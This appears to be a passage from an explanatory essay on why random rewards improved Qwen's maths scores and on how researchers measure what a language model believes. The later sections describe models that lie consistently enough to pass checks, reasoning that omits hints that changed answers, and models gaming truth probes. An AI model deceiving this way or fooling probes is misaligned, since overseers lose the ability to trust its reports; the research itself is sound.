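One explanation is clipping, a safeguard that limits how far an update can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is a fifth in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by a fifth, since that would take it above 1, so only the lower limit ever restricts it. Random pushes up and down then no longer cancel out, and the model comes to favour what it already favoured. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, a habit that helped it in mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. But *Checking the Checkers* also reports an objection that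 the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, which some other strong models show as well.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the large gains to memory. It found a slight improvement on a newer test too, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards had been correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to format its answers properly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the format of the questions had probably made the untrained model look worse than it was.

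*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt brings out useful behaviour a model already has, and that some random training updates happen to strengthen it. The researchers trained two versions of a model on the same text with the same coin-toss rewards, and one changed more than the other. They also trained a model on meaningless strings of text, and the result depended on whether the strings came with an instruction to do mathematics.

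*Checking the Checkers* regards the dispute as open. On any of these explanations, though, the coin tosses contained no information about which answers were right. The correct answers came from what the model had learned earlier, mostly from text by people who had worked the problems out or copied the solutions. So a rise in correct answers after a reward doesn't show that the model learned them from the reward. The results on the fresh test suggest that when a model can't rely on memory, a reward is of little use unless it depends on the right answer.

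### How anyone knows what a model believes

All the evidence that reward changes answers more than judgements depends on measuring judgement separately, and no method does this directly.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a simple way to measure a model's degree of belief, which is to ask it whether something is so and compare the probabilities of its possible replies. If it would say "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with probability 0.2 and something evasive otherwise, its degree of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They acknowledge that this won't work for a model that can lie. Repeating the question, as the MASK researchers do, will reveal a model that lies only under pressure. But a model that has learned to give the approved answer everywhere will look sincere, and it could earn the same rewards in training and pass the same consistency checks as a model that reports what it takes to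 be true.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small program that learns to tell from that activity whether the model is processing a true sentence or a false one. The probe may instead detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether a sentence sounds familiar or whether most people would accept it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes that worked on ordinary statements could fail when a "not" was added.

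A third source is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It can be revealing, but training can change it like any other response. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

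These methods are more convincing when they agree, because they fail in different ways. That advantage may not last if developers make one of them part of the score. A model could then earn a higher reward by becoming more honest, or by changing only what the probe detects or the questioner hears, and training would reinforce either change.
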